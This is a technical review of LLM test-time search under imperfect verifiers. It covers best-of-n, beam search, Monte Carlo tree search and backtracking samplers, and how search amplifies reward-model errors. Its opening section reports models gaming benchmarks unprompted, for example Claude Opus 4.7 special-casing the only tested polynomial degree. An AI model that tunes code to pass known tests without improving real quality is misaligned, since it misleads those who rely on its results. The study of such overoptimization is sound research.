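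Their explanation is that good training strategies are short. A fresh agent given only a 32-token summary of a strategy matched the original agent's result, within a 5% margin, at 38 of 41 checkpoints in the ordinary runs. A summary that short could hold few details of particular validation examples. The need for partial changes is another possible explanation, compatible with the first. Switching the optimizer or the batch size shifts a model's predictions on thousands of examples at once, so the agents could not easily change the prediction for one validation example without changing others. Agents that had the examples could train on them directly.

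Programs can often make such narrow changes, and *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) extends the statistical theory to them. The theory covers a search that is told only which of two programs scored higher on a set of N test cases. If programs can detect what kind of test they are running on and do better or worse accordingly, the score can still overstate true quality by an amount proportional to √(k/N) after k comparisons.

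The proof constructs an attack in which the search picks two kinds of test that are equally common in general and writes a program that does well on the first kind and badly on the second. If this program scores higher than a neutral one, the test set must contain more tests of the first kind. The search repeats this for other pairs, then combines the winning choices into one program. That program is no better than the neutral one in general, because its gains and losses cancel, but it scores higher on this test set. In Gallego's simulation with 48 test cases of 12 kinds, six comparisons inflated the score by 14 points out of 100.

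Gallego's theorem shows only that a suitable attack exists, so calling the result inevitable goes too far. In the accompanying experiments, however, language models did exploit tests in this way without being told to. Three models repeatedly edited programs for graphics processors, and a loop kept each edit that ran faster on a few known settings. Of the 53 final programs that beat their starting point on those settings, 16 failed to do so on a hidden one. An audit attributed nine of these failures to code tuned to the known settings. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 added a special path for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree in the tests. Its program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the tests but 10% slower than the original on the hidden setting. The experiment did not include a batch of independently sampled programs for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much sooner feedback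 led to such code.

### Where learned verifiers differ from a holdout set

A test suite resembles a holdout set because both are finite samples of what a program or model might face. The score of a fixed guess on a holdout set is right on average, and its error comes only from which examples happen to be in the set, so increasing the number of labels, n, shrinks that error. A learned verifier, such as a reward model or a judge, also makes systematic errors, which a larger n would not shrink. The √(log k / n) formula for fixed guesses therefore does not carry over to picking the best of k samples with a reward model.

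A flaw found in a learned verifier also stays useful for longer than knowledge of a fixed set of labels. What an attacker learns about 4,000 labels is useless against a fresh set, so new data easily exposes the overfitting. But a preamble that raises a judge's score on one contract will probably raise it on the next. A search across many questions can find the flaw once and keep using it, and fresh questions scored by the same judge will not expose the problem.

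In another respect, learned verifiers are harder to exploit than the theory suggests. The boosting attack can submit any list of labels, and a majority vote of several lists is itself a valid list. Essays and proofs do not combine like that, because two answers that each raise a reward model's score slightly may contradict each other when a generator merges them, and the gains may not add up as correct labels do on a leaderboard.

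### Measured speed-ups with sound checks

Feedback works the same way whether a slope in the verifier's scores leads to good answers or overrated ones, so experiments with trustworthy verifiers can give some idea of how much it speeds up search in practice. The gains in those experiments are far smaller than the ratio of a million to 21.

In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) had language models propose designs for numerical schemes that solve differential equations. A separate program worked out the coefficients, and a fixed verifier tested each scheme's algebra, stability and accuracy. The results depended heavily on what the proposer knew:

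| Source of proposals | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that saw earlier proposals with full measurements | 66 of 120 | 55.0% |
| Random choices weighted by expert knowledge | 120 of 240 | 50.0% |
| Language models that saw no earlier proposals | 20 of 120 | 16.7% |
| Uniformly random choices | 32 of 240 | 13.3% |

The headline comparison of 55% against 13% mixes the effect of feedback with that of using a language model at all. Comparing the language models with and without earlier results gives 55.0% against 16.7%, or about 3.3 times as many accepted proposals per call. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback either, because de Curtò and de Zarzà drew up separate schedules of models and roles for each condition. The expert-weighted choices did nearly as well without any feedback, so a good starting distribution can replace much of what feedback provides.

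In the same experiment, the models sometimes received a diagnosis of a failed proposal and tried to repair it, but they had no local slope to follow. The verifier accepted repaired proposals about as often as fresh ones (20 of 42 versus 25 of 55). Of 638 failed proposals with an identifiable cause, 637 violated a condition that involves the whole scheme, so changing one part rarely helped. Seeing many earlier results apparently steered the models towards better regions of the design space, even though repairing individual failures gave no clear advantage.

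*ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of a much simpler kind of feedback. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, attempted competition mathematics problems from AIME 2025 under two methods. One method drew k independent answers. The other drew k/2 first attempts and, whenever one was wrong, showed it to the model again, told the model it was wrong and asked it to try something else. Both methods were scored on coverage, using the known answers to judge correctness. At large budgets, the retry method matched the coverage of 2,048 independent answers with about 1.7 times fewer responses.

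A bare "wrong" doesn't tell the model whether it is getting closer, so most of this gain presumably comes from not repeating failed approaches. That is also the only advantage a search has in the needle problem, where it can reduce the number of attempts by at most a factor of two. A language model, however, can also work out why an attempt failed. At very small budgets, independent answers did slightly better. The figure of 1.7 is based on the number of responses, but the model also has to process the failed attempt on each retry, so the reduction in compute is probably smaller.

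## Does tree search do worse than best-of-n when the step scores are unreliable?

The checks in those experiments evaluated finished work. A tree search also needs scores for unfinished solutions, which are harder to judge because a sound start can still lead to a wrong answer. On mathematics problems, these scores usually come from a process reward model or a value model, which estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will lead to the right answer.

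Scoring each step is most useful on long problems. Suppose a solution takes 12 steps and the generator gets each step right a third of the time. Only one complete attempt in 531,441 would get every step right. A search could write 20 candidates for each step and continue from a correct one. It would reach a correct solution 99.6% of the time while writing no more text than 20 complete attempts. This only works if the scores identify a correct step 12 times in a row.

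He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove that beam search can have this kind of advantage. Their search ranks partial answers by how likely the generator is to write them, and uses a reward model only at the end. The main term in its error bound depends only polynomially on the length of the answer, whereas guarantees for best-of-n can involve terms that grow exponentially. But the proof assumes that each start of the best answer is more likely than any other start of the same length. If that were true, always taking the generator's most likely next token would already give the best answer. They also construct a case where the assumption fails and a search that keeps one candidate discards the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

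### How beam search and Monte Carlo tree search use the verifier

Step-level beam search uses the verifier to score candidates after every step and never returns to the ones it discards. If it keeps four partial solutions and writes six continuations of each, a ten-step solution requires about 240 verifier scores. At the end, the search returns the finished solution with the highest score or takes a vote in which each solution's vote is weighted by its score. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes best-of-n as the special case of beam search with one step.

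Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and grows it by repeating four moves:

1. Select: start from the problem and move down the tree, at each fork choosing a branch that has scored well or has had few visits.
2. Expand: have the generator write new steps from the point reached.
3. Roll out: let the generator finish the solution from there without guidance.
4. Update: score the finished solution, and include that score in the average of every branch on the way back to the start.

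A common rule for the first move adds a bonus of c × √(ln N / n) to a branch's average score, where N counts visits to the fork and n counts visits to the branch. Suppose c is 0.5 and the fork has two branches. One averages 0.8 over ten visits, for a total of 1.05, and the other averages 0.6 over two visits, for a total of 1.16. The search goes back to the second branch because its total is higher, even though its average is lower, so one bad score doesn't necessarily end a branch. In this version, the verifier scores only finished solutions. Other versions skip the rollout and score the partial solution directly.

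### Beam search discards solutions that could have worked

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH-500. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. As verifiers, they trained a value model on whether complete solutions ended in the right answer and a process reward model on labels for individual steps. They measured coverage and gave both methods the same number of complete solutions.

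With one complete solution each, the search guided by the process reward model led repeated sampling by over 20 percentage points on GSM8K. Part of this lead may come from the search writing eight candidates for every one it kept. Repeated sampling had overtaken the search by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search guided by the value model at four solutions. At 32, it led that search by about 20 points and the one guided by the process reward model by nearly 30. If both methods had generated the same amount of text, the search would have lost by more.

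The table shows how much coverage DeepSeekMath gained or lost on MATH by using search, in percentage points. Level 5 is the hardest.

| Level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
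| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The last column averages more than 30 points, so the paper's "nearly 30%" seems slightly too low for this generator. The losses also grew on unfamiliar problems. When Yu and colleagues left level 5 out of the training data, the value model's loss on that level rose from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

The finding that most failed searches had discarded every valid candidate comes from runs that used the value model and kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. Yu and colleagues counted a candidate partial solution as valid if the generator reached the right answer in any of 4 attempts to finish it on GSM8K, or any of 16 on MATH. The verifier missed every valid candidate most often when there were only a few.

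In a further test, the search drew candidates at random, with odds that depended on their scores, instead of always keeping the top eight. At the most random setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. On MATH, this nearly random choice was 6.1 points more likely to keep a valid candidate than the verifier's ranking was. This may be because the eight top-scoring candidates resemble each other, so they tend to be wrong together.

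These results are evidence only of wrongful pruning, and lower coverage does not always mean worse final answers. Suppose the generator solves a certain type of problem one time in ten. Then 32 independent attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct solution, but on average only about three are correct, and best-of-32 returns a correct answer only if the verifier scores one of them highest. A search that ends with 32 correct solutions on 70% of these problems and none on the rest has only 70% coverage, but it also returns the right answer 70% of the time. Best-of-32 could do better or worse than that. Coverage matters most when a sound check can pick the final answer, as in formal theorem proving.

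One of Yu and colleagues' results hints that the verifier has blind spots. They varied the number of candidates for the first step but fixed the number the verifier kept. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but in some settings the verifier kept a valid candidate on fewer problems. This can happen only if the new dead ends score higher than the valid candidates. A small scoring error would be enough, so the result doesn't show that the verifier greatly overrated the dead ends.

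### Similar accuracy at a higher cost

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the accuracy of the returned answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and one process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Method | How it uses the verifier | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
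| Best-of-8, by the last step's score | Chooses among finished solutions | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 | Chooses after every step | 71.9% |
| Beam search, keeping 1 of 6 | Chooses after every step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote of 8 | Not at all | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Scores finished solutions to steer later ones | 71.2% |
| Best-of-8, by the highest step score | Chooses among finished solutions | 68.8% |
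| Greedy best-first search | Always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree | 46.0% |

Neither Monte Carlo tree search nor beam search with four survivors was significantly worse than best-of-8, but both generated considerably more text without improving accuracy. Beam search with a single survivor was significantly worse, and choosing from 20 candidates at each step instead of 6 lowered its accuracy slightly, to 71.2%. A stopping rule that decided when to draw more candidates did not close the gap either. Greedy best-first search did far worse than the rest, but it was also the only tree search that finished far fewer solutions than best-of-8, so misleading scores may not fully explain its low accuracy.

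Cinquin and colleagues blame the scores of early steps. Near the end of a solution, the correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5, but ten steps earlier it was only about 0.37. Some of this gap would exist even with a perfect verifier, because a solution that is correct so far can still go wrong. The correlation was also calculated across many problems, so it partly reflects how well the scores separate easy problems from hard ones, whereas a search needs them to rank candidates for the same problem.

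The two best-of-8 rows give cleaner evidence that step scores can mislead, because both methods choose from independent samples without any search. Choosing by the highest step score instead of the last one lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. A solution with many steps has many chances to contain one that the verifier overrates, and choosing by the highest score favors solutions that contain such a step. Choosing by the last score still left room for improvement, since at least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems.

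### Overoptimization on easy problems

The clearest sign that search can exploit step scores comes from an older experiment by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They had PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, solve 500 problems from MATH. They first tried a process reward model trained on human labels of GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-n exploited it easily. They then trained another on PaLM's own solutions, estimating the value of each step by having PaLM finish the solution from that step many times.

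Beam search and best-of-n generated about the same amount of text with budgets from 4 to 256 candidates, so this comparison is fairer than one that counts only surviving solutions. Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets but often did worse at large ones. Lookahead search, which simulates up to three further steps before scoring a candidate, generally did worse than the other methods with the same amount of compute.

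Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them unaided. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, but best-of-n did not. On the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest group. They suggest that the verifier is mostly right about easy problems, so more search mainly amplifies its scoring errors. On harder problems, the generator rarely finds the right answer by itself, so the verifier's guidance can help more than it hurts.

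Their examples of beam search show the score of every step:

- In a problem about converting invented units, the search reaches the correct answer, 40, with a score of 0.92. It then adds several empty remarks such as "And we're done!", most of which score about 0.9. The verifier overrates these remarks as steps, but they do not make the answer wrong.
- In a problem about a geometric series, one step remarks that the decimal expansion of 255/512 contains no 7s. This is irrelevant and also false, since 255/512 is 0.498046875. The verifier gave the step only 0.10, so the search seems to have had nothing better to choose from.
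- In a geometry problem, a correct solution scores between 0.01 and 0.03 for five steps in a row and ends at only 0.39. It probably survived because its rivals scored no better. A wrong solution with a middling score could have displaced it.

None of these three examples shows a wrong answer with a high score, so the falling accuracy on easy problems is better evidence of overoptimization than the examples are.

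Snell and colleagues also report that heavy optimization sometimes produced solutions of only one or two steps. Cinquin and colleagues' tree searches also returned solutions with fewer steps than best-of-n did. In a case study in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), one process reward model gave high scores to short responses and led beam search to wrong answers. Its training solutions averaged 237 tokens. A related model, whose training solutions averaged 333 tokens, led to outputs nearly twice as long.

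Beam search may be especially prone to this error because it compares solutions that rushed to an answer with solutions that are still unfinished. In the problem about units, the correct solution scored 0.32 after two steps but later reached 0.92. If another solution had jumped to a wrong answer at the second step and scored 0.5, a beam search that keeps one candidate would have kept it and dropped the correct solution. Best-of-n would have compared the 0.5 with the correct solution's final score and chosen correctly.

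But choosing the answer with the highest reward can lower accuracy on easy problems even without tree search. In *Rewarding Curse*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that both best-of-n and Monte Carlo tree search, when selecting this way, did worse than a majority vote on easy problems and better on hard ones. Tree search was somewhat more accurate than best-of-n overall. With more samples, the accuracy of both levelled off while coverage kept rising.

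Li and colleagues also found that the highest-reward wrong response to each problem usually gave an answer that appeared fewer than five times among the samples. They attribute this to the reward models having seen too few unusual responses in training. But rare wrong answers may also rank highest because there are so many different ones. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what share of all wrong responses had rare answers.

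### Where guided search wins

Whether search beats best-of-n depends largely on the verifier. Liu and colleagues tested several process reward models with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, using budgets of up to 256. Best-of-n usually won with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow verifiers, while search did better with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math verifiers. Verifiers that were better at scoring individual steps generally led to higher accuracy.

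Which method does better also depends on the generator. In the Qwen2.5 family, search was better for small generators and best-of-n was better for large ones. With the 72-billion-parameter model, best-of-n was best at every level of difficulty. This dependence may help explain why Cinquin and colleagues saw no gain from search with a verifier that worked well for Liu and colleagues. The generator Cinquin and colleagues used was a specialized mathematics model that already did well without guidance, and most of their problem sets were unlike the ones the verifier was trained on.

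The most direct comparison holds the verifier and the final selection rule fixed. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million solution attempts, all completed by the small DeepSeek model they later used as the generator. They tested four verifiers on recent competition problems, with a budget of 256 solutions and a weighted vote to choose the final answer.

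| Verifier | Independent sampling | Guided search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 43.2% | 45.7% | 2.5 |
| Reward model trained on pairs from the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% | 1.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 41.2% | 41.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion parameters | 39.8% | 40.2% | 0.4 |

The margins of error are 0.5 to 1.6 points, so even the largest gain is uncertain, and the two smallest could easily be chance. Still, search seems to be more useful when the verifier is matched to the generator. With the less suitable verifiers, search barely helped, but it did no visible harm.

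The search also selected less aggressively than Yu and colleagues' search. It scored blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of single steps, and kept half of the candidates each round instead of one in eight. Suppose one first block in a thousand contains a flaw that the verifier overrates, and every continuation inherits it. Keeping one candidate in eight can multiply the flawed share by eight each round, so it can fill the whole pool after four rounds. Keeping half can at most double the share each round, so filling the pool takes at least ten. A solution of 16,000 tokens has only about four blocks, so the flaw could affect at most 1.6% of the final pool on average. The final vote offers further protection, because a few overrated solutions cannot easily outweigh many that agree on another answer.

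Better step scores can help even when the search stays the same. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) always used Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and kept four partial solutions. With 12 continuations of each, accuracy was 4.9 points higher with a new process reward model than with a value model trained only on final outcomes, on both problem sets tested. A process reward model trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

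There is less evidence outside mathematics. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge model scored partial responses to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 against a rubric. Beam search improved in every setting when the number of continuations per step rose from 4 to 20 and the number kept rose from 1 to 5. It usually beat a single direct response, but not for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions. Best-of-n improved consistently with more samples.

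*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Its system, Gambit, starts 256 solutions and lets each run for 12,000 tokens before it can branch. It then regularly replaces the 16 lowest-scoring solutions with new branches from the highest-scoring ones. A small network scores the solutions from the generator's internal states, and a weighted vote picks the answer. On problems from the 2024 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters reached 65.0% accuracy with Gambit, compared with 50.8% for an unweighted vote of 256 independent solutions. Gambit also used 61% fewer tokens.

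Much of this gain does not depend on branching, since a system that used the same scorer only to delete weak solutions reached 61.7%. The remaining 3.3 points correspond to about one of the competition's 30 problems. A baseline of independent samples, with a vote weighted by the same scores, would show how much of the gain comes from steering at all.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a search builds on an overrated solution and still recovers. The problem asks for the expected number of regions into which random chords divide a disk, and the answer is 204. The highest-scoring branch in the first generation, with a score of 0.610, answered 203 because it left out the undivided disk, which counts as one region. A later branch started with 31,404 tokens of this reasoning, checked the formula on a smaller case, found the mistake and answered 204. Its score of 0.632 was the highest of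 all. Only 42 of the 256 finished solutions answered 204, but that answer won the weighted vote by 24.0 to 21.8. In an unweighted vote of 512 independent solutions, a wrong answer beat 204 by 90 votes to 34.

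## Why do small scoring errors grow along a search tree?

A tree search chooses among candidates at every step, so scoring errors that hardly matter in one choice can add up over a long solution. Their total effect depends on whether they are random or systematic and whether the search can backtrack.

### A formula for the widest useful beam

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* derives a limit on how many candidates a search should choose from. It assumes that a pool of n candidates contains one correct one, which is better than the rest by Δ, and that the scorer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates then gets a bonus of about σ × √(2 ln(n − 1)). The correct candidate gets no bonus on average, because its score is a single draw. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives the limit:

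largest useful pool = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit is about 3 candidates if Δ/σ is 1, 8 if it is 2 and 91 if it is 3. According to the paper, widening the search beyond the limit makes the results worse.

The accompanying experiment used 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At each step, beam search of width k generated k continuations of each of its k partial solutions and kept the best k of the resulting k² candidates. The two scorers were the process reward model Math-Shepherd and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that generated it. Lower perplexity counted as better.

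| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.4% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 54.3% | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 38.5% | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7% | 75.1% | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2% | 65.4% | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3% | 51.2% | +8.9 |

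The paper concludes that the limit is about 2 candidates for perplexity and at least 16 for the process reward model. It inferred these limits from the same accuracies that the formula should predict, without measuring Δ or σ, so the experiment doesn't test the formula.

### What random noise cannot do

The formula also marks the wrong point. When the bonus equals Δ, the best wrong candidate and the correct one have roughly the same average score, so the correct one still wins about half the time, whereas a random pick from the pool would find it only 1/n of the time.

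Under the paper's own assumptions, the top-scoring candidate is correct at least as often as a random pick, however large the noise or the pool. If Δ were zero, all n candidates would be interchangeable, so each would score highest with probability 1/n. A positive Δ can only raise the correct candidate's chance. Repeating the choice at every step doesn't change this, as long as the noise is drawn independently each time. The table shows the exact chances at the supposed limit.

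| Δ/σ | Pool size at the limit | Random pick is correct | Top-scoring candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 63% |
| 2 | 8 | 13% | 71% |
| 3 | 91 | 1% | 69% |

With Δ/σ = 2 and 80 candidates, ten times the limit, the top-scoring candidate is correct 35% of the time, against about 1% for a random pick. The chance falls as the pool grows only because every candidate added in the model is wrong. If each candidate instead has a 10% chance of being correct and Δ/σ is 1, the top-scoring candidate is correct 34% of the time in a pool of 16 and 52% in a pool of 100, although the formula puts the limit at 3. The paper concedes that its limit is conservative and that search may keep helping beyond it, which is hard to reconcile with its warning that wider search degrades performance.

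So random noise in the scores cannot explain why Llama and Mistral lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. The losses might be due to chance, since the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 and 2.7 points, though part of that spread comes from differences between subjects that affect every width. If the losses are real, perplexity must systematically rate wrong solutions better than correct ones, perhaps because vague or repetitive text is easy to predict.

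The paper also examined 25 biology questions that a single sample got right and the search got wrong. The search's wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores than the single samples' correct ones. A search that selects for a score will usually end with a better score than a single sample, even when it corrects a mistake, so the better scores alone don't establish exploitation.

### A clearer case of systematic error

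Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. They used a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, as the generator and a process reward model for mathematics as the verifier. Their beam search kept five partial solutions, generated five continuations of each, and ranked them by the product of their step scores.

| Problem set | Single sample | Beam search, top score | Beam search, majority vote | Vote of 25 independent samples |
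|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6% | 77.4% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 33.6% | 38.5% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
| ScienceQA | 56.0% | 44.8% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1% | 31.1% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 44.2% | 38.0% | 56.6% | 56.0% |
| Average | 47.9% | 46.0% | 57.0% | 56.2% |

Returning the top-scoring solution did better than returning a single sample on mathematics, but worse everywhere else. On ScienceQA it did worse by 11.2 points, far more than the standard errors of less than one point, so the verifier must have tended to give wrong solutions higher scores than correct ones.

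The majority-vote column shows that most of the loss came from choosing the final solution by score. On ScienceQA, a vote among the five solutions that survived the search was 17.3 points more accurate than the top-scoring solution, so the search had kept plenty of correct solutions that the final choice rejected. Outside mathematics, steering still brought little benefit, because the search with a vote did about as well as a vote of 25 independent samples and generated about a third more text. The main results don't include best-of-25 with the same score, which would show whether independent sampling has the same problem.

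Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a step can be correct without making progress, as when a solution restates the problem. Multiplying step scores barely penalizes such padding. Ten restatements that score 0.99 each lower the product by about 10%, while a single real inference that scores 0.7 lowers it by 30%. When the beam search instead ranked partial solutions by their predicted chance of eventual success, average accuracy rose from 46.0% to 58.7%.

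In tests on 100 questions per set, they also raised the numbers of survivors and continuations together, from one to eight. Ranking by step scores began to lose accuracy at about five on OlympiadBench and three on ScienceQA. Adding random noise to the scores also generally lowered accuracy, and hurt beam search most on ScienceQA. Noise can therefore remove the benefit of guidance, even though it cannot make a search prefer wrong answers. Their own method held up better. It accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on its scores, instead of always keeping the best, and takes a vote at the end.

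### Guidance makes rare answers cheap, including bad ones

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-letter alphabet to study guided generation. A generator writes a string of H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a string is valid if it contains no c. For H = 50, independent sampling needs an average of about 640 million strings to find a valid one. A sampler that checks each letter and redraws every c needs an average of 1.5 draws per letter, or 75 letter draws in all.

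They express this difference with two numbers. *Whole-answer coverage* is the largest ratio of any answer's probability under the ideal distribution to its probability under the generator, and *step-level coverage* is the same ratio for a single step. Both are coverage in Huang and colleagues' sense. Here they are 1.5^50 and 1.5. The compute needed to sample whole answers grows with whole-answer coverage. With exact scores for partial answers, the compute needed for guided sampling grows only with step-level coverage times the number of steps.

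The same arithmetic applies to answers that the verifier overrates. Picking one of 20 continuations can make a step up to 20 times as likely, so 12 such picks can make a whole answer up to 20^12, or about 4 × 10^15, times as likely. Best-of-20 generates the same amount of text but can make an answer at most 20 times as likely. A tree search can therefore easily find a flaw that best-of-n would never find in practice, provided that the steps leading to it score highly.

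He and colleagues find a similar exposure in their beam search, even though the generator's own probabilities guide every choice but the last. The loss in true quality has two main parts. The chance of dropping the best answer during the search shrinks exponentially as the number of samples per step grows. The loss from the reward model's errors is at most about

2 × √(C·ε²)

Here C is whole-answer coverage and ε² is again the reward model's mean squared error. More samples or a wider beam do not reduce this part, and He and colleagues construct cases where the loss is of this order. For the 12-step solution in the earlier example, C is 531,441, so the bound guarantees nothing unless ε² is below about one in two million.

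The expression has the same form as Huang and colleagues' √(n·ε²) for best-of-n, with 4C in place of n. Independent sampling would need around C samples to find the best answer, and would then be about as exposed to the reward model's errors. By this measure, tree search is no more vulnerable than independent sampling with the same ability to find rare answers, but it reaches that level of ability and vulnerability with far less computation.

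The number of samples per step also matters because the search uses them to estimate the generator's probabilities. He and colleagues prove that plain beam search can need on the order of c² samples per step when the right token has a probability of 1/c. With fewer samples, tokens that are individually rare but very numerous can crowd out the right one by chance. Discarding tokens that appear in too small a share of the samples reduces the requirement to roughly c. However, for c = 100, the proof of the c² result needs a vocabulary much larger than 100 million tokens, far beyond that of any language model. The problem is therefore more plausible when each "token" is a whole reasoning step.

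### How a small bias compounds

In the three-letter problem, the ideal score for a partial string is the chance that the generator would finish it without writing a c. Suppose a verifier gives the ideal score, except that it scores a string 10% too high when the last letter is an a. A sampler that picks letters in proportion to these scores writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

In a string of 100 letters, this adds 2.4 a's on average, about half the standard deviation of 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations. The excess grows in proportion to the length H, while the natural variation grows only in proportion to √H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for a bias of ε, the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the ideal one is at least of order ε√H, until it approaches its maximum. This distance is the largest difference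 between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. With a 10% bias, it is about 19% for 100 letters and 98% for 10,000.

Every string the sampler writes is still valid, so the example shows drift but not exploitation. It would show exploitation if too many a's made a string worse. The drift is much stronger in a search that always keeps only the highest-scoring candidate. Such a search writes nothing but a's, even if the bias is a tenth of a percent, because any consistent bias decides every choice.

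A verifier can also mislead a search by scoring choices too late. In a second example, strings consist of 0s and 1s, and the ideal sampler writes a 1 about 73% of the time. If the score after each digit reflects only the digits before it, the sampler can't use it to choose the current digit and writes 1s only half the time. The score shows whether the previous digit was a good choice, but a sampler that only moves forward can't revise that digit.

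Errors do not compound in this way if the scores are consistent, meaning that each partial answer's score equals the average score of its continuations. The verifier is then exact for a slightly different goal, which the guided sampler reaches without further error. But a verifier that learns each score separately from sampled outcomes won't necessarily be consistent.

Beam search can fail even with perfectly accurate scores. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' constructions, applied here to strings of 20 binary digits, the score of a partial string is the average reward over its random completions. A string that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 only if its last ten digits are all 0, so its average reward is 1/1,024. Beam search keeps the partial strings with the highest scores and, unless it keeps more than 512 candidates, ends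 with a reward of 1/512. A sampler that chooses each digit with probability proportional to its score starts with 0 a third of the time and then always earns the full reward. Beam search wrongly prunes the best strings here, without any verifier error, because a partial string with a low average reward can still lead to the highest one.

### A random walk that can go back

To stop errors from compounding, Rohatgi and colleagues adapt an algorithm that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. Their version, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them:

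1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Give each possible next token a weight equal to the generator's probability for it times the verifier's score for the answer with that token added.
3. Give the option of deleting the last token a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current partial answer.
4. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
5. Repeat, and use the true reward as the score once an answer is complete.

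If the scores are exact, the weights for moving forward add up to the weight for going back, so the walk is equally likely to do either. If the verifier overrates a partial answer, the continuations score lower than the partial answer itself, and the walk tends to go back. For example, if a partial answer scores 0.8 and its continuations average 0.2, the walk goes back 80% of the time. The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.

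Suppose the generator writes two possible first steps, A and B, equally often, and one more step completes the answer. A leads to success 10% of the time but scores 0.9. B leads to success half the time and scores 0.5. Among the generator's successful answers, 17% begin with A. A guided sampler that can't go back begins with A 64% of the time. The walk also tries A too often, but it goes back from A nine times out of ten. In the long run, 17% of the complete answers it visits begin with A, the same share as among the generator's successful answers.

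This works because a long walk crosses each link of the tree equally often in both directions, at a rate that depends on the generator's probability and the score at the link's far end. A complete answer has only one link, and its score is the true reward. Wrong scores for partial answers therefore change how long the walk spends on them, but not how often it visits one complete answer relative to another.

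In practice, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first complete answer, which saves time but weakens this protection. In the example with A and B, 26% of first complete answers begin with A, which is still much closer to 17% than to 64%.

### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that every partial score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the walk needs about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ steps for an answer of H tokens. The walk often ends on an unfinished answer, so it may have to run about H times, but a modification that makes it spend more time on complete answers avoids this. Under this bound, scores that are off by a factor of 2 multiply the number of steps by 16, and scores that are off by a factor of 10 multiply it by 10,000. However, the number of steps does not grow exponentially with the answer's length,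 unlike the computation needed to sample whole answers.

A second theorem assumes only that the relative errors are small on average over the ideal sampler's partial answers, and it allows errors in the final reward. The walk then needs more steps, on the order of H⁵, and has a weaker guarantee: it gives most of the ideal sampler's answers at least a reasonable share of their ideal probability.

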